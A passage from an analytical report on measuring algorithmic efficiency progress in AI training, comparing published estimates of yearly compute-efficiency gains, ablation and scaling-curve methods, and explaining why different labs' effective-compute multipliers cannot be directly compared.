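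- Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7x for the most capable models and 3.5x for those with the best recipes. This probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, and the fit credits some of the recipes' contribution to compute.
- Fitting capability to compute and release date in a single regression gave 20x.

These results show efficiency improving severalfold a year, but they don't establish whether the rate is closer to threefold or twentyfold. The index has a clear advantage over the older studies because its benchmarks reflect gains from reasoning and other training after pretraining. However, reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question, and the equation has no term for that, so it overstates the efficiency of recipes that shift compute from training to answering.

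### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is improvement in the best recipes for the most capable models, and it determines how much further a leading lab can get with the same compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) distinguishes two benefits a new recipe can bring: efficiency gains, which are doing the same tasks with less compute, and capability gains, which are doing tasks that earlier systems could not. The paper leaves open how a single measure of software quality should weigh the two.

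Release dates, scores and compute estimates are enough to measure catch-up progress directly. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires extrapolating the old recipe's scaling curve. Estimating the effective compute of a leading lab's newest model requires the same extrapolation, since no older recipe has reached that model's performance.

Suppose a lab trains the most capable model in the world with 10^26 FLOP. A year later, its own improved recipe could produce an equally good model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so its frontier progress is 4x. Meanwhile, a smaller company trains on the first model's outputs and matches it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so its catch-up progress is 20x. The leading lab can't use the smaller company's method to move ahead, because there is no better model for it to copy.

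Followers also have the advantage of knowing that the capability is possible, and they may know some of the methods. The first model to reach a capability may also have used compute inefficiently, which makes the next one look like a breakthrough. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could extrapolate this one-month gain to a yearly gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

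Catch-up may not always be faster. If the old recipe gains very little from extra compute at the frontier, it might need an enormous amount to match a new model, which would make the frontier multiplier very large. Distillation may also matter less than the example suggests, since including distilled models barely changed the capability-index estimate. But this is weak evidence, because developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

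Ho, Denain and colleagues measured catch-up directly as a check on their main result. They sorted models into narrow capability bands and tracked those in each band that set new records for low training compute. Record-low compute fell by 2x to 400x per year across ten bands, with a median of about 10x. They consider this method less reliable than their main one because each band contained few models.

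A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar estimate using models released from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he drew a trend line through the successive models that had reached it with the least compute. The median trend was a 16x efficiency gain per year, and the average, weighted by how much he trusted each level, was about 60x.

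The trends for individual levels ran from about 2x to about 30,000x a year, so the method is very sensitive to which models are in the data. The steepest trend began with Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Newer models may also score higher partly because their developers trained for the benchmarks. The researcher's own overall estimate was more cautious than 60x. He expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

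Which rate to use depends on the question. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x a year for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The paper addresses the risk that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, and catch-up progress is the right measure for that. For two leading labs both working on their next model, a rate near the top of that range would greatly overstate how much either gains from a year's research.

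### How the estimates compare

The table lists the estimates, converted to yearly factors. Intervals are 95% unless otherwise noted. The ranges for the capability index span the results for different model families or capability bands.

| Estimate | Period | Measure of performance | Data | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Matching AlexNet on ImageNet | 15 re-implemented classifiers | 1.7x | None |
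| Erdil and Besiroglu | From 2012 to about 2021 | ImageNet accuracy | More than 100 published classifiers | 2.5x | 1.4x–10x |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint, preferred equation | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | More than 200 language model evaluations | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version, preferred equation | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | Same | 3.9x | 2.1x–12x (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version, all equations pooled | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | Same | about 3x | 1.5x–64x (90%) |
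| Amodei | 2025 | Not specified | A guess | about 4x | None |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 2023–2025 | Index of 38 benchmarks | 179 models for the index, 12 for the slope | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best recipes | 2023–2025 | Same index | Same | 9x | 3x–40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct catch-up | 2023–2025 | Same index | 6 to 12 models in each band | 10x (median) | 2x–400x |
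| MIRI researcher, catch-up | 2023–2025 | Index of 10 benchmarks | Cheapest models at each level | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted) | 2x–200x (80%, around 20x) |

The first five rows cover image classifiers and the pretraining of language models up to 2023, so they can't show whether progress has sped up since. The later estimates are higher, but that doesn't prove that progress has sped up, because they also use broader tests, include post-training and in some cases measure catch-up.

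Amodei's figure of about 4x is close to the middle of the frontier estimates. As Anthropic's chief executive, he can see internal measurements that outsiders can't, so his guess deserves some weight. But he gave no interval or test for it, so nobody else can check it or tell whether it covers the same improvements as the other rows.

For leading labs in 2026, efficiency growth of about 3x to 10x a year seems reasonable, with 6x as a central value. This range is a judgement and is narrower than the formal uncertainty in any of the recent studies.

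Reports that reuse these figures often drop the uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly 2x to 6x a year. That range matches the interval in the preprint by Ho and colleagues, not the much wider one in the conference version. Anthropic's estimate of 35x a year includes 2.8x for better algorithms, which is the yearly factor for an 8-month halving time. If that factor ranged from 1.5x to 64x, the total would range from about 18x to about 800x.

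*From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines the factors differently. It cites growth of about 4x a year in physical compute and the Rosetta Stone paper's 6x for algorithms, which multiply to about 24x. Its own "conservative" estimate for effective compute is 10x a year, which implies only about 2.5x for algorithms. Published growth rates for "effective compute" may therefore differ by more than a factor of three, depending on whether they include post-training and which study of algorithms they rely on.

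*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate indefinitely, even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, this requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough (capability) and to increase the research it does per unit of compute quickly enough (efficiency), with returns greater than 1 on each. The paper estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. This uncertainty about efficiency matters because the estimate is barely above the threshold of 1, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

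Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each input from its range of uncertainty, and 49% of them ended in runaway acceleration. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress did, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Existing estimates disagree about this rate more than about any other input, by a factor of ten. The compute in his model is for running AI researchers, whereas the estimates in the table concern training. Because he takes his rates largely from training studies, including those by Erdil and Besiroglu and by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, he has to assume that the two kinds of efficiency improve at a similar pace.

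The uncertainty in the yearly rate matters less when two labs' baselines are close together in time. If the baselines are a year apart, the capability-index range gives an adjustment anywhere from 1x to 50x. If they are three months apart, the range is 1x to 2.7x, with a central value of 1.6x. These figures assume steady progress, but efficiency gains can arrive in jumps. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone improved efficiency by about 7x, nearly two years of average progress, and they warn that their method cannot reliably measure progress over short periods.

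## Measuring what new techniques save inside one lab

The yearly rates that outsiders infer from published models average over many developers and techniques. A lab can measure its own gains more directly, because it has the recipes and can train the same kind of model with and without a new technique. The result is the technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the lab would have to increase compute to get the same benefit without the technique.

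### Training with and without a technique

The lab picks several sizes of training run and trains a model with each recipe at every size. For each model it records the loss, its error in predicting unseen text. It then fits a scaling curve to each recipe's results:

L = E + A / C^γ

L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. A and γ depend on the recipe, and a larger γ means a steeper curve. Rearranging the formula gives the compute a recipe needs to reach a given loss:

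C(L) = (A / (L − E))^(1/γ)

The gain from a new recipe is the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same loss. On a graph of loss against compute, with compute on a log scale, the gain appears as the horizontal distance between the two curves.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) applies the method to a new way of passing information between a Transformer's layers. The researchers trained models at four sizes, used the same amount of text for every recipe at each size, and counted the extra operations the new technique requires. At the largest size, the new technique's loss was 2.7% lower than an ordinary Transformer's. On average across the four sizes, the ordinary Transformer needed 1.58x as much compute to reach the same loss. Two competing techniques had gains of 1.35x and 1.30x.

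Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute because scaling curves are shallow. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that training on the same text many times raised the loss by only 2% to 4%, but this was equivalent to losing 19% to 33% of the compute.

The conversion from loss to compute also gets more sensitive as models improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fits E = 1.9 and γ = 0.093 to a modern Transformer. On that curve, a 1% lower loss is equivalent to 21% more compute at a loss of 4.4, the level reached by the paper's small models. At a loss of 2.5, which the curve predicts for a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, it is equivalent to about 60% more. Random variation between runs that would hardly matter in a small test could therefore look like a substantial gain in a large one.

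Both recipes also need careful tuning. "On the Origin" first trained an LSTM with the settings that the LSTM's developers had recommended in 2017, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which is more than the whole advantage the paper measured for the Transformer at small scale. If dropout had stayed on, the paper would have credited the Transformer with savings that came from fixing the LSTM's settings. METR's definition of effective compute allows the old recipe three months of adaptation for the same reason.

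### Techniques added after pretraining

Loss on ordinary text says little about techniques that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used benchmark scores instead. They defined the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p.
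2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute and given the new technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates the gain from a technique using published results rather than new experiments. It looks for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, and the ratio of their training compute gives a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. It beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those tests was more than 20x. There was no significant gain on translation, even though one of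 the tools was a translator.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20x on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought (prompting the model to reason step by step) | More than 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Verification (a second model picks the best of 100 attempts) | More than 26x on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200x |
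| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10x on a coding benchmark | None | About 80x |
| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | More than 3,900x on following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the study exceeded 5x, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But a lab couldn't just multiply its physical compute by one of these gains, because more training compute improves a model at nearly everything, while most of these techniques help with particular tasks. Davidson and colleagues point out that a 5x gain on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. To get a single multiplier, the lab would have to decide how much weight to give each benchmark.

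The gains also depend on the underlying model. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for chain of thought with more recent models, they found smaller gains. Sometimes no gain can be calculated, because a model without the technique can't do the task at any size anyone has trained. Davidson and colleagues left open how gains change with training compute and how much several techniques would add when combined.

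Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. "On the Origin" cites a 2025 estimate that the shift to them was worth about as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute, but they also use far more compute to answer each question. Such difficulties may be why Anthropic measured gains after pretraining in months instead of compute.

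### Removing one component at a time

Researchers can measure pretraining techniques under more controlled conditions with an ablation experiment, in which they take a complete modern recipe, replace one component with its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model then needs. "On the Origin" did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, retuning the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each version. All versions were compared at a loss of 5.3, the lowest they could all reach.

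| Change from older to newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input (GeLU to SwiGLU) | 1.17x |
| Method of encoding word order (sinusoidal to rotary) | 1.44x |
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Simpler formula for the rescaling (LayerNorm to RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate during the run | Less than 1.05x |
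| Optimiser (SGD to AdamW) | 1.87x |

The paper's appendix gives 1.67x for the optimiser. That comparison is especially sensitive to tuning because SGD performed very badly when the model processed more than 128 pieces of text at a time.

All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, came to less than 10x at this scale. The researchers added published estimates for techniques they couldn't test, such as mixture-of-experts models, and still got less than 100x, far short of the 22,000x implied by the trend that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found.

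In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted techniques into compute-independent ones, which should help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which should help mainly in large runs. They then trained small GPT-style models at two sizes and measured combinations of techniques. The compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. That trend fits the theory, but matching the baseline saves no compute, so these experiments don't show how much the compute-dependent techniques save in large runs.

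Sanderson and colleagues used results from other papers to estimate how much compute some techniques save. They estimated a gain of 20x to 50x for the Transformer by comparing its original machine translation results with those of earlier systems. A base Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP had done at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10^19. They estimated a gain of about 7x for mixture-of-experts models from a comparison with a dense model that used the same number of operations. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 11 times as many chip-hours, but considered this comparison less reliable because the chips and many other parts of the recipes differed.

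Different teams can get different gains for the same technique. For rotary encoding, Sanderson and colleagues found 1.7x and "On the Origin" found 1.44x, while an earlier study had found 1.1x to 1.3x. The true gain may depend on how much text the model processes at once, since rotary encoding is partly meant for long texts. According to "On the Origin", papers that introduce a technique generally report much larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others. A lab's internal figures could have the same bias if the team that invented a technique also measures it.

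### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The ablation results left most of the 22,000x unexplained, so the "On the Origin" researchers looked at whether gains changed with scale. The scaling formula shows how fast they change. If recipe a is new and recipe b is old, both have the same E, and the new run uses compute C, then

gain = (A_b / A_a)^(1/γ_b) × C^(γ_a/γ_b − 1)

The second factor equals 1 when the two recipes have the same γ, and grows with C when the new recipe's γ is larger.

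The researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with comparable compute. They fitted γ = 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4 times larger with every tenfold increase in compute. They also trained a "Retro" Transformer, which replaced four of the modern components with older ones. Its γ was 0.089, close enough to the modern Transformer's that the researchers treated the gains from those components as constant across compute scales. Even this small difference would multiply the gain by about 1.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, or by nearly 2 over a millionfold increase.

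The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, the researchers who trained the Chinchilla model found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. "On the Origin" uses the Chinchilla scaling law in a formula for how much compute the older advice wasted. The waste rises from about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP to 9.4x at 2 × 10^23, and would reach about 46x at 10^25. These figures are calculated, and nobody trained models at those sizes to check them.

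At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which "On the Origin" takes as the compute frontier for 2025, the extrapolated total gain over an LSTM is 21,400x. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 846x and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10x, which together give about 8,500x. Everything else gives about 2.5x. The paper reports that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 91% of the gains, measured as a share of the logarithm of the total, which suits factors that multiply.

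The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The frontier value extrapolates to a million times more compute. Llama 3.1 405B used about 190 times as much compute as that, and if the fitted curves held that far, the Transformer's advantage would be another seven or eight times larger.

The researchers tested how much the extrapolation depends on the gap between the two values of γ. Their central estimate for the 2023 frontier in this test was 3,360x, about half the 6,930x in the abstract. When they made the gap 25% larger or smaller while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had data, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the gap without fixing the curves there, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for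 most of the gain in every case. So the experiments are good evidence of which changes mattered most but weak evidence of the size of the total gain.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies the paper's curves to a scenario in which developers had kept their training runs at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have improved about 155x between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400x. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would still have come from the Transformer.

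Scale dependence also makes the growth rate depend on the baseline. "On the Origin" illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new techniques. Their multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against a dense Transformer.

The constant 2x in that example is doubtful. Forethought cites two studies which both found that the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. One estimated a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20x gain at 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute, so the size of the gain is still unsettled.

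Other gains may shrink with scale. Removing low-quality text from the training data helps small runs, but Forethought cites a paper claiming that the benefit fades as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, a lab that measured data filtering in small runs would overstate its effect on a full run. The same lab would understate the effect of mixture-of-experts models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Loss is a poor measure of these gains because it depends on the test text. "On the Origin" includes no experiments on data, but it cites a large comparison in which one carefully selected dataset gave a claimed gain of 10x, while most common web datasets were within 3x of each other.

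There is even less evidence about reinforcement learning. Forethought expects its benefits to grow with scale, partly because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce that success. But no public study has measured the gain at a range of compute levels, as "On the Origin" did for pretraining.

All of this makes small experiments a risky way to choose techniques. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A lab that tested only at small scale might have rejected some of them.

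### Why separate gains don't multiply

A lab might test each new technique by itself and multiply the results, so that a 2x technique and a 3x technique would make the recipe 6x more efficient. This works only if neither technique affects how much the other helps.

Multiplying the ablation gains for the Retro Transformer's four older components predicts that the modern recipe should be 3.43x more efficient, but comparing the two fitted scaling curves gives only 1.33x. The researchers suggest that the components of a modern recipe are adapted to one another, so an old part does more damage there than it did in the old recipe, where the other parts suited it.

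The direction of the error depends on how the techniques interact and on whether the lab adds them to the old recipe or removes them from the new one. The table shows two invented cases in which techniques A and B together cut the compute needed from 12 × 10^20 FLOP to 3 × 10^20, a true gain of 4x.

| | Compute with A only (10^20 FLOP) | Compute with B only (10^20 FLOP) | Product of gains when adding each to the old recipe | Product of gains when removing each from the new recipe |
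|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B work best together | 8 | 8 | 2.25x | 7.1x |
| A and B do much the same job | 4 | 4 | 9x | 1.8x |

The Retro Transformer result resembles the top row, where removing techniques one at a time overstates the total. A lab that tests new ideas by adding them to its current recipe would understate the total if its techniques work best together, and overstate it if they do much the same job.

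"On the Origin" also compares the LSTM with the modern Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 16.66x, but the measured gain is 6.28x. The appendix shows a similar shortfall, with 21.7x predicted and 7.9x measured. The LSTM comparison adds little new evidence, because the predicted 16.66x is roughly the measured 4.69x gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer times the same 3.43x. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from the four components already tested.

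The result also depends on how the researchers measured the gain. According to a footnote, using the training curves of individual models rather than the fitted scaling curves would have given a gain from Retro to modern of 2.7x instead of 1.33x. The prediction of 3.43x would then have been too high by a factor of only 1.3. This may be the fairer comparison, since the ablations used a single model size. Multiplying separate gains probably overstated the total in this case, but the amount is uncertain.

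A lab can avoid the problem by comparing last year's complete recipe with this year's. Tests of single techniques are still useful for deciding what goes into the recipe.

### Two ways to measure a year's progress

Even when comparing complete recipes, a lab must still choose the scale at which to compare them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this choice with a hypothetical company that trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and improved algorithms.

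The obvious way to calculate the gain is to extend the scaling curve of the company's 2025 recipe until it reaches the 2026 model's performance. The old recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match that performance, so the gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3x, which Davidson rounds to 3x.

The company can instead test the 2026 recipe with only 2025's compute. It trains a smaller model with the 2026 recipe and 10^25 FLOP, and finds that the 2025 recipe would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so the gain is 2.5x.

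Both figures are correct. The 3.3x is the right multiplier for the effective compute of the 2026 model. The 2.5x measures how much the company would have gained from its research without more training compute. The 2026 recipe gains more from extra compute than the 2025 recipe, so the 3.3x includes a benefit that the company got only by scaling up.

The distinction matters for Davidson because, like Tadepalli, he is interested in runaway acceleration with a fixed supply of chips. The 2.5x is the right input for that question, and using the 3.3x would make such acceleration look more likely than it is. He thinks the error is small if a company compares recipes from around the same time. In another hypothetical example, mixture-of-experts models save 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25. If a company discovered such a technique and then increased its compute a thousandfold before measuring the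 gain, most of the measured gain would come from the extra compute. If it measured the gain after a single year in which its compute tripled, much less of the gain would come from the extra compute.

Davidson doesn't know which calculation the companies use. He guesses that they use the first, and that rumours of efficiency gains of 10x a year come from it. No company seems to have published enough detail to confirm his guess, and he asks them to release the figures needed for both calculations.

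A lab can't measure its newest model against an older baseline by multiplying its yearly gains either, even if it has calculated each one correctly. Suppose the company in Davidson's example had also found that its 2025 recipe was 3x as efficient as its 2024 recipe, at the size of the 2025 model. Multiplying the two yearly gains gives 10x, so the 2026 model would have an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP relative to the 2024 recipe. But matching the 2026 model with the 2025 recipe would take 10^26 FLOP, ten times the compute at which the company measured the 3x gain. If that gain grows with compute as fast as the 2026 recipe's gain over the 2025 recipe does, it would be about 5.5x at 10^26 FLOP, and the effective compute would be 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

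The right multiplier for effective compute is also the harder one to measure. To calculate it, the company has to extend its 2025 curve to 10^26 FLOP, ten times the largest run it ever trained with the 2025 recipe. To calculate the 2.5x multiplier, it has to extend the curve to only 2.5 times the size of that run. But it then needs an extra training run of 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute of the 2026 model, unless it is willing to estimate that result from smaller runs as well.

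## Why one lab's multiplier cannot be applied to another

A lab that has tested its own recipes carefully knows roughly how much compute its baseline would need to match its new model, and a rival can know the same about its own recipes. But each lab's figure is in operations of its own baseline, which the other lab has never run, so the two figures can't be compared without knowing how efficient one baseline is relative to the other.

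### The baseline ratio

Lab A spends C_A FLOP on a model and claims an efficiency multiplier of M_A over its baseline recipe, bA. Lab B spends C_B and claims M_B over its own baseline, bB. As before, C_r(p) is the compute that recipe r needs to reach performance p, and here p is the performance of A's model. Converting A's figure into B's units takes three lines:

A's effective compute on A's baseline = C_A × M_A

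A's effective compute on B's baseline = C_A × M_A × C_bB(p) / C_bA(p)

A's effective compute / B's effective compute = (C_A × M_A) / (C_B × M_B) × C_bB(p) / C_bA(p)

The first line is the definition, which equals C_bA(p), the compute A's baseline would need to match A's model. The second line replaces that with C_bB(p), the compute B's baseline would need. The third line divides by B's own figure. The last factor, C_bB(p) / C_bA(p), is the baseline ratio, which is above 1 if A's baseline was more efficient and below 1 if B's was.

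Suppose lab A uses 10^26 FLOP and claims a multiplier of 6, while lab B uses 3 × 10^26 and claims 1.5. A's effective compute is then 6 × 10^26 and B's is 4.5 × 10^26, so A seems to be ahead by a third. But B's multiplier may be small because its baseline was already good. If B's baseline needed only a third of the compute that A's did to reach the same performance, B's effective compute measured against A's baseline is 13.5 × 10^26, more than twice A's. A is ahead only if B's baseline needed more than three-quarters of the compute that A's did.

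Neither lab can calculate the ratio alone. A can estimate C_bA(p) by training its old recipe at several sizes and extrapolating, but only B can do the same for C_bB(p), because B keeps its recipes secret.

A shared test shows which of two finished models has more effective compute, because effective compute measured against any single baseline rises with performance. The result also limits the baseline ratio. In this example, if B's model beats A's on the test both labs used for their multipliers, the ratio must be below 0.75. None of this can be checked if either model is unreleased.

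### Curves that cross

The baseline ratio can also change with the level of performance. Suppose the two baselines have these scaling curves, where x is training compute in units of 10^24 FLOP and the remaining loss is the part of the loss that more compute can still remove:

A's baseline: remaining loss = x^(−0.15)

B's baseline: remaining loss = 1.1 × x^(−0.17)

| Remaining loss | Compute A's baseline needs | Compute B's baseline needs | Baseline ratio |
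|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.8 units | 14.3 units | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 450 units | 384 units | 0.85 |

Lab A's baseline is more efficient than lab B's below about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and less efficient above it. If both labs report an effective compute of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, A has the better model, with a remaining loss of 0.70 against B's 0.73. If both report 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, B has the better model, with a remaining loss of 0.39 against A's 0.40. A baseline ratio measured in small runs would therefore give the wrong ranking at the scale of a frontier model.

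Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten architectures and found that the best architecture could change with the amount of compute. At the second-smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, a variant designed by automated search, scored 66.2 on a set of language-understanding tests and the ordinary Transformer scored 65.3. At the next size up, the Evolved Transformer scored 70.5 and the ordinary Transformer scored 74.0. The ordinary Transformer scaled best of all the architectures, but it wasn't the best at every size.

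Training data can cause crossings too. The last section's claim that filtering stops helping at large scale comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Then they trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data many times. The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six with little compute and the best with enough. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of doing better on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions.

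Mohri and colleagues predict that for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text could start to outperform training on text selected by one common filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is thousands of times more compute than today's training runs use, so this crossover shouldn't affect current comparisons, but labs with less text could reach one earlier. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports a similar pattern for models trained on captioned images. At the smallest compute budget, keeping only the 10% to 20% of images that best matched their captions gave the best results, and keeping 40% gave the worst. The benefit of the strictest filter shrank quickly as compute grew, because the model saw the same images repeatedly.

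Some evidence also suggests that the curves don't cross. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) compared a Transformer with an LSTM on machine translation and found that the same exponent fit both as training data grew. If that held for compute, the baseline ratio would be the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found different slopes for those two architectures in language modelling, but nearly the same slope for its old and new Transformers. The relative efficiency of those two Transformers changes by about 1.1x for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.36x in the invented example. Since the leading labs all appear to use some form of Transformer, their architectures alone probably don't make their curves cross sharply. Differences in data and mixture-of-experts designs are more likely to cause sharp crossings.

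### The same problem in economics

Economists have the same difficulty when they compare the output of two countries with different prices. Suppose country A makes 100 loaves and 40 shirts, and country B makes 40 loaves and 100 shirts. In A, a loaf costs 1 and a shirt costs 3, so A's output is worth 220 and B's is worth 340. In B, a loaf costs 3 and a shirt costs 1, so A's output is worth 340 and B's is worth 220. Each country looks about a third smaller than the other at its own prices. Economists call this the index-number problem, and better measurement can't solve it, because the answer depends on which country's prices they use.

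A lab's baseline recipe determines how many operations a given level of performance converts to, so the ratio between two models' effective compute depends on which baseline is used. If two models have remaining losses of 0.7 and 0.4, the better model has 42 times the effective compute of the other on A's baseline and 27 times on B's. Both figures are correct. Economists comparing countries with different prices often use the geometric mean of the two results, which here is about 33. They can do this because prices in both countries are available, but nobody can look up both labs' curves of loss against compute.

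The comparison is imperfect because the two countries swap places depending on the prices, while changing the baseline only alters the distance between two finished models. The order of the models can change, however, when a lab measures performance on a weighted mix of tests, as Anthropic planned to. The weights then have the same effect as the prices. A lab that is strong in coding ranks ahead if coding has a large weight, and may fall behind if science does.

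Economists also estimate technological progress as a residual, the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI researchers conventionally do the same when they divide capability by training compute and call the result algorithmic quality. To show how this can go wrong, the paper gives a deliberately extreme model:

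capability = min(Q, T) × T

Better algorithms help only a lab that has enough compute to use them. Suppose two labs have algorithms of the same quality, Q = 100, but one has training compute T = 10 and the other has T = 50. Their capabilities are 100 and 2,500, and dividing by compute gives 10 and 50. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the larger lab's algorithms are five times as good. Real algorithms are surely less dependent on scale than this, but the same bias affects any estimate of the baseline ratio from two labs' scores and compute.

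### Different tests and different training data

Even labs with identical baselines can report different multipliers if they measure performance differently. Tay and colleagues compared an ordinary Transformer with a variant that used gated linear units, a different type of internal layer, at a size where the variant needed only about 2% more operations per step. The variant was better at predicting text, but after fine-tuning it scored 2 to 4 points lower on all three sets of language tests. Two labs could therefore disagree about whether the new layer was an improvement, depending on whether they measured text prediction or scores on those tests.

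Text prediction is a poor measure for another reason. A model tends to do better on text that resembles its training data, so losses that two labs measure on their own text aren't directly comparable. "On the Origin" notes that even the loss that no model can remove varies between datasets, with published estimates from 1.68 to 2.01. The slope relating the remaining loss to compute also varies. The paper measured 0.093 for its Transformer, while the Chinchilla researchers measured 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Cutting the remaining loss by 10% is worth 3.1 times the compute on the first slope but only 2 times on the second.

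*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, reports an experiment by Patel and Han that does not use loss to compare models, for this reason. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, six years of better data were equivalent to a 12x increase in compute, and six years of better model recipes were equivalent to a 3.7x increase.

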